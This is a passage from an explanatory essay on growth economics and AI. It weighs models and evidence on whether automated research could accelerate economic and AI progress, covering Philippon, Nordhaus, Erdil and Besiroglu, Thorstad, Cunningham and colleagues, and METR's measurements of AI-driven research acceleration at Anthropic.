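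The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density by about 3 million. By 2014 each researcher was therefore adding far more transistors per chip than in 1971, though a smaller percentage. Whether ideas have become harder to find thus depends partly on whether technology naturally grows by percentages or by amounts.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages

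The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, grows by constant amounts. He finds that a straight line fits better than an exponential in American data since the Second World War and in data for 23 countries. He allows the slope to change occasionally, as it did in the United States around 1930. Between these changes, the percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises.

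Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a few decades. Suppose productivity rises from 100 to 244 over 72 years. If the rise is linear, productivity gains 2 points every year, so its growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If it is exponential, the growth rate stays at 1.2 per cent. Halfway through, the values are 172 and 156, only 10 per cent apart. But after another century, linear growth would bring productivity to less than twice 244, and exponential growth to about three and a half times 244.

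The slowdown in productivity growth since the early 1970s supports Philippon's claim that productivity rises by constant amounts. But the slowdown could have occurred without such a law, because in Jones's equation growth also slows when research effort grows more slowly.

The longer record is harder to fit with a single straight line. American output per person rose an average of $24 a year between 1820 and 1870 and $414 a year between 1973 and 2008. Philippon can account for this with capital accumulation and breaks where the slope changes. But a line that steepens at intervals can approximate an exponential, or even a hyperbola, and each extra break makes the model more flexible. His results are good evidence against assuming that productivity will keep growing at its past percentage rate, but they don't show when the next break will come.

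### How AI could restore the feedback

If AI could do research, people could spend extra output on computers that do more research, much as extra food once supported a larger population. A simple model shows under what conditions this would make growth accelerate.

Let K be the stock of machines, including computers that run AI. Output is

Y = A·K^a,

where a describes how far more machines alone can raise output. The rest depends on inputs that money cannot readily multiply, such as people and land. Suppose that machines do all the research, and that technology keeps pace with them according to A = K^r. By Jones's equation, r is λ/β, so doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^r. If people reinvest a fixed share of output, represented by s, the stock of machines grows according to

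dK/dt = s·K^(a+r).

If a + r is above 1, this is the hyperbolic equation with B = a + r − 1. If a + r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. In reality technology would lag behind K, which changes the speed of growth but not the threshold.

Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 for the whole economy implies an r of about 0.3. The table combines that r with two levels of automation, a. An a of 0.4 is roughly the share of income that now goes to owners of capital, and an a of 0.9 represents an economy in which machines can do nearly everything. Both cases start with the stock of machines growing by 3 per cent a year.

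| Year | Machines, a = 0.4 | Growth | Machines, a = 0.9 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0% | 1 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 3.5 | 2.1% | 6 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 8.5 | 1.6% | 98 | 7.5% |
| 150 | 17 | 1.3% | 100,000 | 30% |

With a at 0.9, the stock becomes infinite in year 167. Ideas are equally hard to find in both columns, so the difference between them comes entirely from automation. Even above the threshold, growth accelerates slowly at first and is still only 4.3 per cent after fifty years. If r were 1 instead of 0.3, the stock would become infinite in year 37.

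### A single task that machines cannot do

Under the formula K^a, a large number of machines can make up for a shortage of people. This is not true of many kinds of work, because every step has to be finished before the result is useful.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can do 90 days of the work, but a person has to spend the other 10 checking the results. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. At a hundred times faster, it takes about 11 days, and however fast the AI gets, the total can't fall below 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into it when human code review became the bottleneck.

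Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a growth model in 2017 and found that when tasks depend on one another, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year can produce steady growth. The machines keep improving, but the tasks that people still do account for an increasing share of costs. This would explain why two centuries of automation did not accelerate American growth. Growth in the model can still rise sharply once machines can do the last essential task, so the benefits may be modest until automation is almost complete.

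### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was about to accelerate sharply in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If computers are increasingly replacing other inputs, several changes should appear in the economy before growth accelerates. The table lists the main ones.

| Prediction | US data before the recent AI boom | Passed? |
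|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Slower since the early 1970s, apart from a revival around 1995–2004 | No |
| Wages grow faster as workers get more capital | Slower growth than in the decades after 1945 | No |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No sustained acceleration | No |
| Spending shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | Fast-improving industries have tended to lose share | No |
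| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | Rising over the long run | Yes |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Up by several percentage points since about 2000 | Yes, slowly |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the trends that favoured one were slow. If capital's share of income started at 40 per cent and rose by 5 percentage points every 20 years, it would take 200 years to reach 90 per cent.

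These tests are useful because they could have produced the opposite result, and a few of them do not depend on fitting a curve to total output. But they would detect an acceleration late if AI first sped up research inside a few companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, a change that would be barely visible in national statistics.

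### Erdil and Besiroglu against Thorstad

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, reviewed the case for an acceleration in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by roughly 30 per cent a year, about ten times the current rate.

Their main argument is that people could manufacture AI workers. If a company doubles its factories and its AI workers, it should roughly double its output, which makes a close to 1 in the model above. Any positive return to ideas then raises the total above the threshold, however hard ideas are to find. They add that the AI workforce could grow very quickly, and that automating many tasks in a short period could cause a large one-off rise in output.

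Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. They did not think high confidence in explosive growth was justified.

The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that self-improving AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that the claim is so unlikely at the outset that it needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters have mostly shown only that it is possible.

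Thorstad gives several reasons for doubt. The best documented is that ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, agricultural research spending rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He also uses the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law as a warning for AI.

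Falling research productivity does not by itself prevent acceleration, however. The chip industry's β of 0.2 implies an r of 5, so doubling research effort would eventually multiply chip density by 32. If chips could design their successors, and their research output rose in proportion to their density, progress would accelerate despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad's more important objection is therefore that large gains in hardware produce much smaller gains in intelligence, which contradicts the model's assumption that research output rises in proportion to chip density.

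Erdil and Besiroglu's claim also requires much less than the one Thorstad attacks. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would double every two years and eight months. That could happen with a very large number of AI workers no cleverer than people, so a person can consistently think that such growth is plausible and that an intelligence explosion is not.

They also disagree about what counts as an extraordinary claim. Growth of 30 per cent looks extraordinary compared with two centuries at 1.7 per cent, but less so to someone who accepts Roodman's account of the past ten thousand years. The ancient data are weak, so the comparison with that longer period is a poor basis for confidence.

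### Cunningham's estimate of the feedback in AI research

Cunningham and eight other economists estimate the strength of a narrower feedback loop, in which AI improves the methods for training AI. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and computing power stay constant. This condition is stricter than the one in the economic model above, where extra output buys more machines.

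Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of training methods, and it doubles when developers need half the computing power to reach the same capability. The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers, and an acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

| Link in the loop | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort | 1 | Both have roughly tripled each year |
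| Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of growth in efficiency | 6.5 | How scores rise with computing power |
| Growth in research effort for each index point | 0.09 | Productivity reported by Anthropic staff |

Growth here is measured in natural logarithms, so one unit means multiplying by about 2.7. Given the first two numbers, each index point would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points the index has risen since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which gives 9 per cent a point. The product of the three numbers is then 0.56.

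With a loop of 0.56, each gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain 0.56 times as large, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. AI could therefore double the pace of progress without causing a runaway acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues stress that the estimate is very uncertain. They think the fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, but they also cite a study in which efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows how strong the loop is under different assumptions, with the growth of research effort unchanged.

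| Yearly growth in efficiency | Staff twice as productive | Staff four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

One of these plausible combinations already exceeds the threshold. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added nearly 19 per cent, which also exceeds the 15 per cent threshold.

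The calculation leaves out several possible bottlenecks. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and some improvements in training methods only help at larger scales. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the easily reached fruit, after which further gains become much harder. AI might also improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including parts of AI research, but improve less at other work in the economy.

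The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 implies a factor of 1.8. He argues that returns diminish at every step, even if AI does all the research. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he adds that running more agents in parallel solves problems faster but soon stops helping with harder ones. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his answer.

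### Measures from inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish some of the missing data. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in over 90 per cent of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

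OpenAI's figures also show a steep rise in the use of coding agents. In a chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on them rises from near zero in February to about $600 in late August.

Neither measure shows how much faster research became. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and still save little time if people had to do the slowest ones. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report found that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

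METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which seems to contradict this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

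The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is less than double. METR's figure also covers two more months and newer models. Still, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

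METR's finding weakens one of Naam's arguments. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam wrote in a September post that he saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. But the evidence has serious limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index consists of easily checked tasks, and progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow, so the true acceleration could be smaller than measured. Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treats these quick self-assessments as very weak evidence.

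Critics also point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its capabilities, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs are compatible with METR's result, but they mean nobody has yet observed the acceleration continuing with inputs held constant.

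METR has tried to measure AI's research contribution more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. Six AI models, given a highly optimised version to start from and budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. The contest is narrow, but outsiders can repeat it and track the results over time.

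### How much the long record adds

Two centuries of steady growth are fairly strong evidence that an important invention does not, by itself, speed up growth. Electricity and computers transformed many industries, yet American growth stayed within a narrow range. A forecaster who knew only that AI was another technology of that kind should expect growth of perhaps 1 to 3 per cent a year.

The record is much weaker evidence about AI that can replace researchers and most other workers. Since the demographic transition, no economy has been able to turn extra output into extra researchers, so nobody has observed what happens when one can. With the same λ and β, Jones's equation produces steady growth if research effort grows at a constant rate and can produce acceleration if extra output increases research effort. The data since 1820 therefore cannot settle whether growth would stay steady or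 accelerate with such AI.

The record helps to estimate how much automation an economic acceleration would need. With an r of 0.3, a would have to exceed 0.7 even if machines did all the research, whereas capital's share of income is now about 0.4. AI research could reach its own threshold for acceleration much earlier, because its methods have improved far faster than the economy as a whole. AI capability and output per person could then follow different growth curves for years.
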